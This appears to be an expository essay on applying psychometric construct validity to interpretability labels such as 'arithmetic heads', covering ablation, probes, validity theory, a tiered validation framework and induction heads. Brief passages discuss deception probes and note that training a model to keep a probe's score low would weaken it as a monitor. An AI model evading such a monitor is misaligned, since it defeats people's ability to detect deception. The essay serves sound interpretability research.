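# Construct Validity of Capability Labels Attached to Model Components

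## Model components, localization methods and construct validity in brief

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks turn inputs into outputs. Researchers in the field often name part of a network after something the network can do, so the literature contains arithmetic heads, knowledge neurons and deception directions. Such a name is a *capability label*, and the part it names is a *component*. Asking whether a label fits is much like asking what justifies calling a questionnaire an "anxiety test", a question psychologists took up in the 1950s. Their answer is called *construct validity*, the degree to which evidence and theory support interpreting a measurement as a measure of the attribute in its name.

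An experiment on the language model Llama-7B shows how a component gets its label. The model has 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads, which are small units that move information between positions in a text. Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis*, disabled the 1,024 heads one at a time by setting each head's parameters to zero. After each removal, they measured accuracy on 1,600 prompts with two-digit addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The intact model answered 74.8% correctly. Removing any one of 976 heads lowered accuracy by 2 points or less, and only three heads lowered it by 10 points or more when removed. Removing head 22 in layer 17 caused the largest drop. Accuracy fell from 96.8% to 42.9% on addition and from 94.4% to 72.3% on subtraction, but much less on multiplication (56.6%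 to 50.5%) and division (51.4% to 48.2%). Division depended more on head 19 in layer 14, and removing that head reduced division accuracy to 13.8%.

Yu and Ananiadou call the few heads with large effects "arithmetic heads" and conclude that arithmetic ability "resides within" them. Removing these heads reduced accuracy about as much on one-digit problems as on three-digit ones, which led them to suppose that the heads store one-digit facts such as 3 + 5 = 8. But removing a head could also lower accuracy if the head only fetched the numbers for another component to add, so the drop alone does not show that the head does arithmetic. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes three such heads in Llama3-8B. They serve all four operations, and each copies one input token to the last position, together covering both operands and the operator. *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models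 in Arithmetic Calculation* (2024) found that the heads with the most influence on calculation attend mainly to the numbers or to symbols such as "+".

The Llama-7B screening also used only arithmetic prompts, so it could not show whether the heads matter for anything else. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared effects on target and unrelated tasks in Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. Zeroing as few as five heads cut scores on the target task by up to 60% and left scores on unrelated tasks largely unchanged. The researchers claim only that such heads are necessary, not that they are sufficient, because a model that kept its task-specific heads but lost most of the others did badly. They also found "universal heads", whose removal damages many tasks at once.

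Even a selective loss can have more than one explanation. Bair and colleagues identified their math heads with GSM8K, a set of school word problems that models usually solve by writing out the working first. Liu (2026), in *The Readout Shortcut*, found that three small models mostly take the final answer from the last number in that working. When Liu put a wrong number there, two of the three repeated it 87 to 95% of the time. A head could therefore be necessary for GSM8K because it copies numbers from the working. The five math heads also matter on a separate arithmetic dataset, so copying probably does not fully explain their role, but accuracy alone cannot show how much it explains.

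### The parts that get labels

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The running vector at each position is the *residual stream*. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, write the work of one layer as two additions (they leave out a normalization step):

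x_mid = x + Attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Each block only adds to the stream, so the final vector is the sum of the starting vector and every block's output. This lets researchers speak of one part's contribution. The contributions are not independent, though, because each block's output depends on what earlier blocks added.

The attention block is itself a sum over *attention heads*. One set of weights in a head determines which earlier positions it draws on, and another determines what it takes from them and adds to the current position. The *MLP block* (for multilayer perceptron, also known as the feed-forward network) works on each position separately. Its output is a sum over *neurons*:

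MLP(x) = Σ s_j v_j, where s_j = σ(k_j · x)

Here k_j and v_j are fixed vectors for neuron j, and σ is a nonlinear function. The neuron activates more strongly when the residual stream matches k_j more closely, and it adds v_j in proportion to its activation. Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons in each layer, or more than 350,000 in total.

Single neurons are hard to label because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore also label *directions*, which are vectors in the space of activations that may involve many neurons. One way to find directions is to train a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as combinations of a few directions from a very large set. A *circuit* is a subset of components, together with their connections, that is thought to produce some behavior.

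None of these units is obviously the right one. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) argue that networks do not naturally divide into neurons, heads or layers, and note that heads, like neurons, have mixed roles. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that "feature" can mean a neuron, a direction, a sparse autoencoder dictionary element or a node in a circuit, so two studies that report a feature for the same capability may be describing different kinds of object. Sharkey and colleagues also distinguish two ways of working. A researcher may start with a component and ask what it does, or start with a concept, such as deception, and search the network for something that matches. In the second approach, the researcher has the label before finding the component.

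### The methods that earn them

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from a model's activations. High accuracy from a linear probe means that the information is, in the terms of *Through the Bottleneck* (2026), linearly accessible at that point in the network, but not that the model uses it. A linear probe's weights form a vector, so a successful probe also supplies a direction that researchers can name. In *steering*, the experimenter pushes activations along such a direction while the model runs, to try to bring about the behavior expected from its label. Because a probe's direction can be used for steering, *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) treats probes and steering vectors together.

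The Llama-7B experiment uses *ablation*. The experimenter sets a component's output to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and measures how much the model's accuracy changes. A large loss suggests that the model needs the component. Ablation can also improve accuracy. In *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026), removing a small set of heads raised the SmolLM3 model's arithmetic accuracy from 70.40% to 83.50%, so a head can also affect arithmetic by interfering with it.

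In *activation patching*, the experimenter replaces an activation instead of deleting it. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the method with a model that completes a sentence about the Space Needle with "Seattle". Adding noise to the "Space Needle" tokens makes the correct answer much less probable. The experimenter then copies one activation at a time from the clean run into the noisy run and measures how much of the lost probability returns. Activations that restore much of it carry information that the answer depends on.

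Both methods need a separate run of the model for each intervention, which takes a lot of compute when there are hundreds of thousands of neurons. *Attribution methods* estimate the effects without intervening on each component separately. A common version uses the gradient, the rate at which the output F changes as a component's activation o changes, and approximates the effect of removing the component as −∇F · o. This approximation is good for small changes, but removing a component is often a large change. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend screening with gradient scores first, then intervening directly.

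Agreement among several of these methods is better evidence than any one result, but it can still mislead. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) examined attention heads that passed three common checks: the head was necessary, a probe could read the relevant information from it, and restoring its activity repaired the output on the same prompt. Passing all three did not imply that these heads' computations would carry over cleanly to another prompt.

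### Why psychologists needed construct validity

According to *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement*, theorists before 1950 treated validity as a statistical index and a fixed property of a test. They correlated test scores with an outside standard, called a *criterion*, and took the correlation as the test's validity. This works well when people agree on the criterion. An employer can check whether a block-stacking test predicts job performance without needing to know what the test measures. An examination can instead be valid because it fairly samples a syllabus, provided everyone accepts that syllabus as the definition of the subject.

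Anxiety has no agreed criterion and no syllabus. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives an account of such cases that grew out of the work of an American Psychological Association committee. In one example, a psychologist suspects that patients who count the dots in a figure during a drawing test are showing "compulsive rigidity", and uses a psychiatrist's rating of the same trait as the criterion. But the psychiatrist has rated an easygoing patient as rigid, partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Straightening a blotter is no better a sample of rigidity than counting dots, so the criterion needs validating as much as the test does, as would any criterion used to check it.

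Cronbach and Meehl dropped the demand for a single criterion and relied on a pattern of evidence instead. They use *construct* to mean an attribute that is postulated to explain test performance and cannot be observed directly. Its *nomological network* is the set of predicted links between the construct, other constructs and observations. A criterion may still be useful at the start. People first trusted the thermometer because it roughly agreed with their sense of hot and cold, and they stopped deferring to that sense once thermometer readings proved more regular and fitted a theory of heat. Benchmark accuracy could serve as a similar temporary criterion for a component's label.

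One of their cases closely resembles ablation. The psychologist Porteus found that patients did worse on his maze test after brain operations but no worse on conventional verbal tests, and argued that the maze was therefore the better measure of "planfulness". The two results together are more informative than the maze result alone, but they do not show that the impaired ability was planfulness, since a deficit in spatial ability might produce the same pattern.

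Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned part of this program into a procedure. *Convergent validity* is agreement between different methods meant to measure the same construct. *Discriminant validity* is separation between measures meant to capture different constructs. Campbell and Fiske required both because every test combines a trait with a method, and some of the variation in scores, the *method variance*, comes from the method. Researchers who measure only one trait or use only one method cannot tell how much of the variation comes from each. The matrix makes that comparison possible by tabulating the correlations among several traits, each measured by several methods. The same problem arises when a study identifies attention heads using one kind of ablation on one kind of prompt.

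### Reliability, and what validity belongs to

A measure is *reliable* to the extent that it gives consistent results when one repeats it. Classical test theory, which Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) summarize in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, treats an observed score X as a true score T plus random error E. Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores:

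ρ = var(T) / var(X)

Low reliability limits all other evidence. Random error does not correlate with other variables, so however good the theory behind the test, the correlation between X and any other variable cannot exceed √ρ, where ρ is the reliability of X. With a reliability of 0.49, the maximum correlation is 0.7.

Results from language models can depend on small details of wording. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on such models, describes an experiment in which relabeling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the moral preferences that earlier work had reported. The corresponding check for a component is to reword the prompts or draw a new set and see whether the same head still ranks first.

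A label could pass that check and still be wrong. Campbell and Fiske describe reliability as agreement between maximally similar methods and validity as agreement between maximally different ones. They reprint a 1937 study that used an activity wheel to measure hunger and thirst in laboratory animals. Repeated measurements agreed well, at .83 for hunger and .92 for thirst. But the hunger and thirst scores correlated with each other about as highly, at .87, so the wheel was largely measuring the same thing under both names.

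In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick (1995) argues that validity is a property of a score's interpretation, not of the test itself. He combines the older types of validity into one overall judgment, based on evidence that includes correlations with a criterion, the sampling of content and even the social consequences of using a test. A score here is any summary of consistent performance, including that of objects and institutions, so a drop in accuracy after ablation qualifies. The drop from 96.8% to 42.9% in Llama-7B, for example, could be interpreted as "this head does addition" or "this head fetches the operands". Evidence can favor one interpretation over the other without casting doubt on the measurement.

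Messick names two main ways an interpretation can fail. In *construct underrepresentation*, the test covers too little of the attribute, as when an arithmetic test has only two-digit problems. In *construct-irrelevant variance*, the score also depends on something else, as history test scores depend on reading ability. Some of the Llama-7B prompts spell their numbers out as words, so removing a head that helps the model read number words would also lower the score.

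Some theorists require more than a well-supported interpretation. Under a 2004 causal theory of validity that Lin draws on, the attribute must exist in the system and changes in it must cause changes in the score. Lin's example is a model that endorses the statement "I worry about the future". Its answers may form an orderly pattern even if nothing in the model corresponds to anxiety. Interpretability researchers can test the causal condition more easily than psychologists can, because they can change an activation directly and observe the output. Existence is harder to establish, because a network may have separate components that fetch operands, recall number facts and copy results into place, but no further part that is its arithmetic ability.

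## What a capability label claims about a component

A researcher who calls head 22 in layer 17 of Llama-7B an "arithmetic head" could mean any of six things, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Meaning for an arithmetic head | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | The head's activation carries information about the problem, such as an operand | A probe reads the information |
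| Necessity | The model does worse at arithmetic without the head | Ablation lowers accuracy |
| Sufficiency | The head, perhaps with a few named others, is enough for arithmetic | Arithmetic survives when the experimenter disables the rest |
| Specificity | Arithmetic depends on the head and other tasks do not | Ablation leaves other tasks alone, especially related ones |
| Operation | The head performs a stated step, such as copying the second operand to the last position | Interventions change what that step predicts and nothing else |
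| Generality | The claim holds for new prompts, and similar heads in other models do the same | Tests on reworded prompts and other models |

A label may claim that a component is sufficient for a capability or that it is necessary, and these claims are largely independent. Suppose two heads can each supply the fact that 3 + 5 = 8. Each is sufficient for that step but not necessary, so ablating only one changes nothing. If instead one head fetches the 3 and another fetches the 5, each is necessary but not sufficient. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) sets out six similar levels of claim about features. The lowest is that some decoder predicts better with the activation than without it, and the highest is that an account predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to. The review warns against treating the levels as a chain of logical implications.

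In practice, a circuit can be necessary for a task without being specific to it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that ablating one task's circuit damaged performance on an unrelated task about as much as ablating that second task's own circuit, at least for circuits made of whole heads and MLP blocks.

"Arithmetic head" does not state an operation, whereas "head that copies the second operand" does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the difference between causal relevance and causal role. A claim about other models also needs a stated function, because a head's position, such as head 22 in layer 17, does not identify its counterpart in another model. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) treats a shared function as the minimum for saying that components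 of two models do the same thing. Similar development during training would add confidence, but the paper does not require it.

It is easy to report one of these claims when the evidence supports another. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* uses refusal as an example. Suppose a probe on one layer predicts whether a model will refuse a request, so that p(y | h) ≠ p(y), where h is the layer's activation and y is 1 if the model refuses. This supports the statement "refusal is decodable from this layer" but not "this layer computes refusal", because an earlier layer might encode another concept that affects both the activation and the refusal. Now suppose the researcher replaces the activation with a chosen value and the model refuses more often. This shows that intervening at this layer changes refusal on the tested prompts. It does not show that the researcher has found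 *the* refusal mechanism, since other routes could produce refusals, or that the intervention would work against new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusal).

The same paper includes a pilot study of how common such wording is. The researchers took 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and compared what each method could establish with the usual meaning of verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates". In roughly half the claims, the verb could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. They attributed this to the field's immature terminology, so the figure is better read as a measure of ambiguity than as an error rate.

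### Two ways to map a test onto a network

Psychological testing involves a test, the people who take it, their scores and an attribute that the scores are meant to reflect. There are two ways to map these onto a neural network, and they differ in what counts as a mistake.

In the *monitoring mapping*, a component's activation is the score and the attribute is a state of the model. With a deception probe, for example, each answer the model gives is like one person sitting the test, and the attribute is whether the model is deceiving anyone in that answer. The probe makes an error when it gives a high score to an honest answer or a low score to a deceptive one. It might give a high score to a villain's lines in a story, for example, because they resemble lies.

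In the *localization mapping*, the test is the method that finds components. In the Llama-7B screening, for example, the test covered 1,024 heads, each head's score was the accuracy the model lost without it, and the attribute was membership in the part of the model responsible for arithmetic. An error is including a head that does not belong or leaving out one that does. Wrong inclusions matter because so few heads pass. A screen that wrongly flagged 1% of the 1,024 heads would produce about ten false arithmetic heads, while only three heads in Llama-7B had large effects.

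Omissions can happen when a model has backup components. In the small model GPT-2, researchers have described a circuit of 26 heads for *indirect object identification* (IOI), which means completing a sentence such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a book to" with "Mary". Mechanistic Validity, a 2026 framework for judging claims about circuits, points out that some of these heads are backups. Removing only a backup head has little effect because the main heads still perform the task, but the backups become active when an experimenter removes the main heads. Whether leaving them out is an error depends on whether "the circuit" means only the parts that work in normal operation or also those that take over after damage, so the researcher has to define the term before anyone can count errors.

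People sometimes use a single label, such as "deception direction", to mean that a component tracks deception, helps produce it, or both. A component that does one may not do the other. A direction could track deception accurately without contributing to it. A head could be essential to producing lies and still be a poor indicator of deception, because it is equally active when the model tells the truth.

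### Whether a part can have a capability

One objection is that labels such as "arithmetic head" make a mistake of grammar, whatever the evidence. The philosopher Peter Hacker and the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett raised it in 2003 against scientists who write that the brain believes, decides or interprets. According to a review of their book *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they call this the *mereological fallacy*, which means attributing to parts of an animal what belongs to the whole. They follow Wittgenstein, who held that it makes sense only of a human being to say that it sees or is blind. They therefore consider "the brain thinks" senseless rather than false. They argue that psychological words apply only to things that can behave in the relevant ways, such as crying or limping when in pain, which a brain cannot do.

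The argument also applies to networks. Llama-7B can answer 37 + 25 correctly or incorrectly, but head 22 in layer 17 only adds a vector to the residual stream, so it cannot give an answer at all. On this view, "the head does addition" wrongly attributes to the head something that the model does.

The objection has little force against the monitoring mapping, because people can use a deception probe without saying that the direction deceives. It is more serious for localization, where the usual reply comes from *functional analysis*, which explains what a system can do by the simpler things its parts can do. Cummins argued in *Functional analysis* (1975) that scientists refer to a part's function to explain a capacity of the system that contains it. For example, some single-celled organisms avoid bursting in fresh water because they have a contractile vacuole, a small chamber that expels excess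 water. The capacity to avoid bursting belongs to the organism, and the vacuole contributes to it by doing something different and simpler.

This reply lets us attribute functions to components, but it also suggests that many capability labels are badly chosen. If the head copies an operand, "operand-copying head" names its contribution, while "arithmetic head" names the capacity that the contribution helps explain. The broader label could be harmless shorthand for "the model does arithmetic, partly by means of this head". Some philosophers similarly defend "the brain thinks" as a figure of speech in which the part stands for the person. The shorthand is a problem only when someone infers from it that the head would add numbers in another setting, or that removing the head would remove only the model's ability to do arithmetic.

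Cummins also identified a problem with defining a function as any effect that contributes to some activity of the whole. The heart's sounds contribute to keeping the circulatory system from being quiet, but making sounds is not the heart's function in circulation, as pumping blood is. One therefore has to specify which capacity needs explaining. The same structure can also play different roles. Contractile vacuoles, for example, also occur in marine species, where excess water is not a problem. A head's function may likewise differ between kinds of prompt, so a label should include the capacity the head helps to explain and the inputs on which it does so.

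One test for whether a part belongs in the explanation of a behavior comes from the philosopher Carl Craver's work on mechanisms. As Mechanistic Validity describes it, the part and the behavior must be *mutually manipulable*. Intervening on the part must change the behavior, and changing the inputs to bring about the behavior must change what the part does. Ablating an arithmetic head tests only the first condition. Testing the second requires comparing the head's activity on arithmetic prompts with its activity on similar prompts that need no calculation. A head that contributed the same on both would fail, even if removing it ruined the model's arithmetic.

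A network may not have parts that suit capability labels. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) distinguishes structural decomposition, which divides a system into physical parts, from functional decomposition, which divides its work into operations. Localization is the attempt to match those operations to parts. If the steps of addition are spread across many heads that also do other things, a functional decomposition can correctly describe how the model adds even though it would be wrong to label any one of those heads an addition head.

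### Why a causal result does not name its cause

*The necessity of construct and external validity for deductive causal inference* (Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel, 2025) gives a general reason why even a careful ablation cannot settle what a component does. In its example, a fictional laboratory wants to increase turnout for jury service. It randomly sends half of those summoned in one Californian county a standard reminder postcard, and the other half a postcard that warns of fines or imprisonment. The warning raises turnout by 10%, and the laboratory concludes that "enforcement messages cause juror turnout". It then repeats the experiment in a wealthier neighboring county and finds no effect.

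The experiment in the first county was sound. It estimated the average treatment effect,

ATE = E[B(A = 1)] − E[B(A = 0)],

where A is 1 for people who receive the warning and B is 1 for people who turn up. But A and B only record which card went out and how the court classified the response. The warning card also had more text on it, so its length could have caused the effect. Calling the cause an "enforcement message" requires the further assumption that the threat was the active ingredient, and the randomization does not supply it. Esterling and colleagues write the full claim as "α causes β in γ" and identify four ways for it to be wrong: the cause is not α, the relation is not causal, the effect is not β, or the relation does not hold in conditions γ. Good experimental design protects mainly against the second.

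Ablation studies are in an unusual position here. A juror receives only one postcard, so the laboratory never sees what the same person would have done with the other. An interpretability researcher can run the same prompt with and without the head and, with random sampling turned off, observe both outcomes. That makes it much easier to show that the intervention had an effect than it is in social science. The remaining doubts are mostly about the labels:

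- **The cause.** "Loss of the head's computation" may be the wrong description, because zeroing a head also gives later layers inputs unlike those they normally receive. Hu and colleagues cite a parallel in zebra finches, where suddenly silencing one brain region stops the birds singing, but after permanent damage to it they recover.
- **The effect.** The drop in accuracy may reflect trouble reading number words and not a loss of arithmetic.
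- **The conditions.** The result may hold only for the templates in the Llama-7B prompts.

Esterling and colleagues want a causal claim to follow deductively from stated assumptions. That is a high standard, and a researcher could reasonably settle for a label that the evidence makes probable. Even then, more ablations of the same kind would not help much, because each would leave the same doubt about what it removed. To reduce that doubt, the researcher needs a theory of what the head does and tests for which rival theories predict different results.

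### Whether the construct has to exist

Psychologists disagree about how much a validity claim commits them to. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and Van Heerden (2004), whose causal theory Lin draws on, take the realist position that the attribute must exist and cause the scores. On this view, a deception probe is valid only if the model has some real state of deceiving and that state produces the probe's score. A probe that responded to a topic common in lies would not be valid, however accurate it was on the test set. For localization, there must be a fact about which components belong to the arithmetic mechanism before anyone looks for them, and belonging to it must cause a component's high score.

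A realist about capability labels must also hold that the capability itself is real. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats a language model's capabilities as constructs in the psychologists' sense. It argues that recognizably solving mathematical problems does not give "mathematical reasoning" any independent theoretical standing. "Arithmetic" might be a convenient name for several abilities with little in common, in which case a search for its location would have no single target.

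Non-realists reply that some tests work without any theory of this kind. A company can use a satisfaction survey to choose between two versions of a service, then check whether profits rise, without knowing whether each customer has a definite quantity of satisfaction. On this view, validity is about whether scores are good enough for a stated use, and it can change when the use does. In an example from the debate, applicants to American medical schools start choosing science courses over the humanities just to raise their admission test scores, and the test may become worse at identifying good students as a result. A realist has trouble explaining how the test's validity changed, since it is unclear why the relation between scores and the underlying attribute should have changed. A non-realist can explain the change as the scores becoming less useful for selecting students. A deception probe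 could similarly become less useful if developers trained a model to keep the probe's score low.

The disagreement affects how to interpret the results when two methods find different circuits for the same task. If "the circuit" just means whatever a given method returns, the results describe different things and do not conflict, but if it means a real structure in the model, at least one method is wrong. Mechanistic Validity adopts what it calls a moderate realism, the view that circuits are real and the methods for finding them are fallible.

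The reasonable position depends on how the label will be used. A developer who needs an alarm for known kinds of lie can be a non-realist, as long as they report how often the alarm is right and for which lies. Those results give no reason to trust the alarm on new kinds of lie. Someone who removes a "deception circuit" and expects the model to stop deceiving people in unfamiliar situations is relying on the realist claim, and needs evidence that the circuit was a single mechanism for deception.

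### The Mechanistic Validity framework

Mechanistic Validity is the most detailed attempt so far to turn these distinctions into rules. It covers claims of the form "component C implements computation T in model M" and sorts the evidence under five headings. *Construct validity* concerns whether the claim names a coherent entity, *measurement validity* whether the instrument is trustworthy, *internal validity* whether the evidence is causal, *external validity* whether the result generalizes, and *interpretive validity* whether the explanation of the mechanism goes beyond the evidence. Messick's definition of "construct validity" is broader and would include most of the other four.

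Its strictest rule is about falsifiability. Before collecting evidence, researchers must name a metric m, a threshold τ and a dataset D, such that

m(C, D) < τ ⇒ the claim is disconfirmed.

*Construct Validity*, from Mechanistic Validity, gives an example of a result that would count against a circuit's label: faithfulness below 0.50 on paraphrased prompts. Faithfulness measures how well the circuit alone reproduces the full model's performance. The condition must include a threshold, so "if faithfulness is low" is not enough, and the test must use different prompts from those used to find the circuit. This rule is meant to prevent excuses after the fact, such as calling a circuit "distributed" when faithfulness turns out low or "general-purpose" when it turns out unspecific. Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* (2026) goes further and proposes requiring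 researchers to register a prediction before they generate the test data, then test it blind on models they have not yet examined.

The framework places each claim in one of five tiers instead of giving it an overall score. A claim must meet every condition of a tier to enter it. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* defines the tiers as follows.

| Tier | Main requirements beyond the tier above it in this table |
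|---|---|
| Proposed | A defined construct, a testable prediction and at least one measurement |
| Causally suggestive | Ablating the components does more damage than ablating a random set of the same size |
| Mechanistically supported | Sufficiency, specificity, and replication across prompts, ablation methods or random seeds |
| Triangulated | Agreement between methods with different assumptions, and success on new kinds of prompt or another model size |
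| Validated (within scope) | A known function for every component, a confirmed new quantitative prediction and a tested boundary |

The weakest type of evidence sets the tier, so strong causal results cannot make up for an unreliable measurement. Two verdicts fall outside the sequence of tiers. A claim is "disconfirmed" if the evidence contradicts it and "underdetermined" if a rival claim fits the evidence equally well. For example, a circuit that completes Python documentation might track which variable is which, or it might just copy from a fixed position.

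The project does not apply its tiers consistently. Mechanistic Validity's *The Five Validity Types* states that no published interpretability paper has reached the Validated tier, but Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies* puts two published results there. One is an account of how a one-layer transformer learns modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face). The other is a theory, tested in toy models, of how networks pack many features into few dimensions. According to Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 5*, the account of modular addition explains every weight matrix, correctly predicted a periodic pattern in the model's confidence, and has a known limit, since the mechanism fails on multiplication. The statement that no paper has reached the tier could be true if it is only about full-scale language models, but it does not say so. The restriction "within scope" cannot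 reconcile the two pages, because it is part of the Validated tier's definition.

The falsifiability rule creates a larger problem. A claim is supposed to stay at Proposed, whatever the other evidence, unless it comes with a condition, stated in advance, that would falsify it. The project says it knows of no published circuit paper that states a quantitative condition in advance, so every published circuit would be rated Proposed. But *Case Studies* rates the IOI circuit as Causally suggestive and *induction heads*, which help a model continue a sequence it has seen before, as Triangulated. The project calls the rule "aspirational but enforceable going forward", which suggests it graded older work more leniently. Its ratings of published circuits are therefore best read as informed opinions about the evidence rather than results of applying the rules.

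The numerical thresholds are conventions. A head counts as a copying head if its copying score, computed from its weights, is above 0.5. Two methods agree well enough if the Jaccard index of the components they pick is at least 0.5, and each member of a circuit must add at least 0.02 to faithfulness. The project does not derive these numbers from a theory or from data on which past claims held up. Its own estimate of the Jaccard index for the IOI circuit, about 0.67, is the same as the value in a worked example with hypothetical head counts. Other frameworks have the same weakness. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) acknowledges that the thresholds in its own scheme may lack theoretical grounding and will need empirical calibration. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) offers a checklist that asks for clear evidence on points such as necessity, sufficiency and stability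 across random seeds. A conventional threshold cannot show that a circuit with a score of 0.51 deserves its name and one with 0.49 does not, but it can still satisfy the falsifiability rule, because researchers prevent excuses by fixing the number before they see the result.

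## Nomological networks: what else should be true if the label is right

If a head copies operands, removing it should lower accuracy on arithmetic. The head should also attend to the operands, and its weights should suit copying. Cronbach and Meehl based construct validity on consequences like these. In their view, saying what an attribute is means stating the laws in which it occurs. These laws, which may be statistical, make up its nomological network. Some must involve observations, or no result could count against the theory.

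Cronbach and Meehl illustrate the procedure with an imaginary test X, whose scores correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed a psychology exam. One proposal is that X measures proneness to anxiety. Another is that it measures academic ambition, since ambitious students might sweat at the same news. The researcher works out what else each proposal implies. If X measures anxiety, its scores should correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness, with how much painful electric shocks disrupt thinking, and with an established anxiety scale. In the example they do, at .45, .55 and .68. The ambition proposal implies correlations with social class and career aims, but these are negligible. If the anxiety predictions had failed, the researcher could have changed the test or the network, perhaps by splitting anxiety into types, but would then have needed new data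 to test the revision.

Successful predictions support a label more strongly when they differ from one another. Cronbach and Meehl describe a personality scale that psychologists developed on patients diagnosed with psychopathic personality. Hunters who had carelessly shot someone also scored high on it, as did professional actors. The two groups have no obvious behavior in common, yet clinicians could predict both results from a rough theory of the trait.

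Few psychologists do this work. As a result, Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, the validity of many popular measures is unknown. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) recommends the method for language models, as a middle way between requiring that an attribute exist and asking only whether its scores are useful. A construct gets its meaning from its place in the network, so researchers can start building the network before they settle whether the construct exists. The paper concedes that it is hard to build a network for something as complex as reasoning.

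### Building a network for a component

Components are in some ways easier to work with than personality traits, because researchers can read a model's weights, alter its activations and retrain it. *Induction heads* are the best-developed example. An induction head continues repeated sequences. If token A was followed by token B earlier in the text and A appears again, the head makes B more likely. This description implies at least five things that researchers can check.

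| Link | Prediction | Result that would count against the label |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | On repeated random tokens, the head attends to whatever followed the current token last time | It does so only for familiar phrases |
| Weights | Attending to a token raises the model's score for that same token | The weights favor other tokens |
| Behavior | Disabling the head makes repeated text harder to predict | Disabling a random head does as much harm |
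| Training | The head forms when the model becomes better at continuing repeated text | The improvement comes long before the head |
| Other models | Heads that pass the same tests exist elsewhere | Other models continue repeated text without them |

Mechanistic Validity uses induction heads as its example of a well-connected construct. It treats a circuit that relates only to the behavior researchers used to find it as a redescription of the data. Many labels have far fewer connections than the induction head label, including those on sparse autoencoder features, which are often based mainly on the texts that activate the feature.

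### Induction heads: the links that held

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied 34 transformers with up to 13 billion parameters at many points in training. They defined an induction head by two properties, prefix matching and copying. For the *prefix-matching score*, they repeated a sequence of 25 random tokens four times and measured how much of a head's attention went from each token to the one that had followed it in earlier repeats. Because the tokens were random, the head could not predict them from common phrases learned in training. For the *copying score*, they measured how much the head's output raised the *logit* of the token it attended to, compared with the other tokens in the sample. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before converting scores into probabilities.

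Some of the larger models had a few heads with high prefix-matching scores but negative copying scores. Those heads attend to the right earlier token and make it less likely to be predicted, so they are not induction heads.

Researchers can also check copying from the weights, without running the model on any text. Let W_E be the matrix that turns tokens into vectors, W_OV the matrix that determines what the head adds when it attends to a token, and W_U the matrix that turns vectors into logits. Their product M = W_U W_OV W_E gives the head's direct effect on the output, with M_tj as the amount by which attending to token j raises the logit of token t. Mechanistic Validity defines a weight-based copying score over a vocabulary V:

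CopyScore = (1/|V|) Σ_t M_tt / max_j M_tj

The score is 1 if, for every token t, no other token raises the logit of t more than t does. Heads with other roles need different checks. For example, a head that helps a model complete "The war lasted from 1732 to 17" with a later year should have weights that raise the logits of later years and lower those of earlier ones. Hanna and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 in 2023. These checks cover only a head's direct effect on the output. Olsson and colleagues found a head that helped with translation and scored 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying, and they suspected that later layers process its output further.

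In small models without MLP blocks, the scores from random text correlated well with measures that Olsson and colleagues computed from the weights. The weights also show how the head locates the token to copy. A *previous-token head* in an earlier layer writes information about each token into the position after it. The induction head uses this information to attend to a position that comes right after an earlier occurrence of the current token, and copies the token at that position. Because this requires two layers of attention, models with one layer should have no induction heads, and none of the ordinary one-layer models developed them.

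The predicted link between induction heads and in-context learning during training also held. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning, the use of earlier text to improve later predictions, by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this advantage rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of prediction error) early in training, in the same period that induction heads formed. Because both changes might have had a common cause, such as the model learning to combine its layers, the researchers altered the architecture so that a head could match on the previous token without help from another layer. One-layer models then showed the improvement, and two-layer models showed it earlier than before. This is better evidence than the shared timing, but a common cause remains possible, since the change might also make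 other mechanisms easier to learn.

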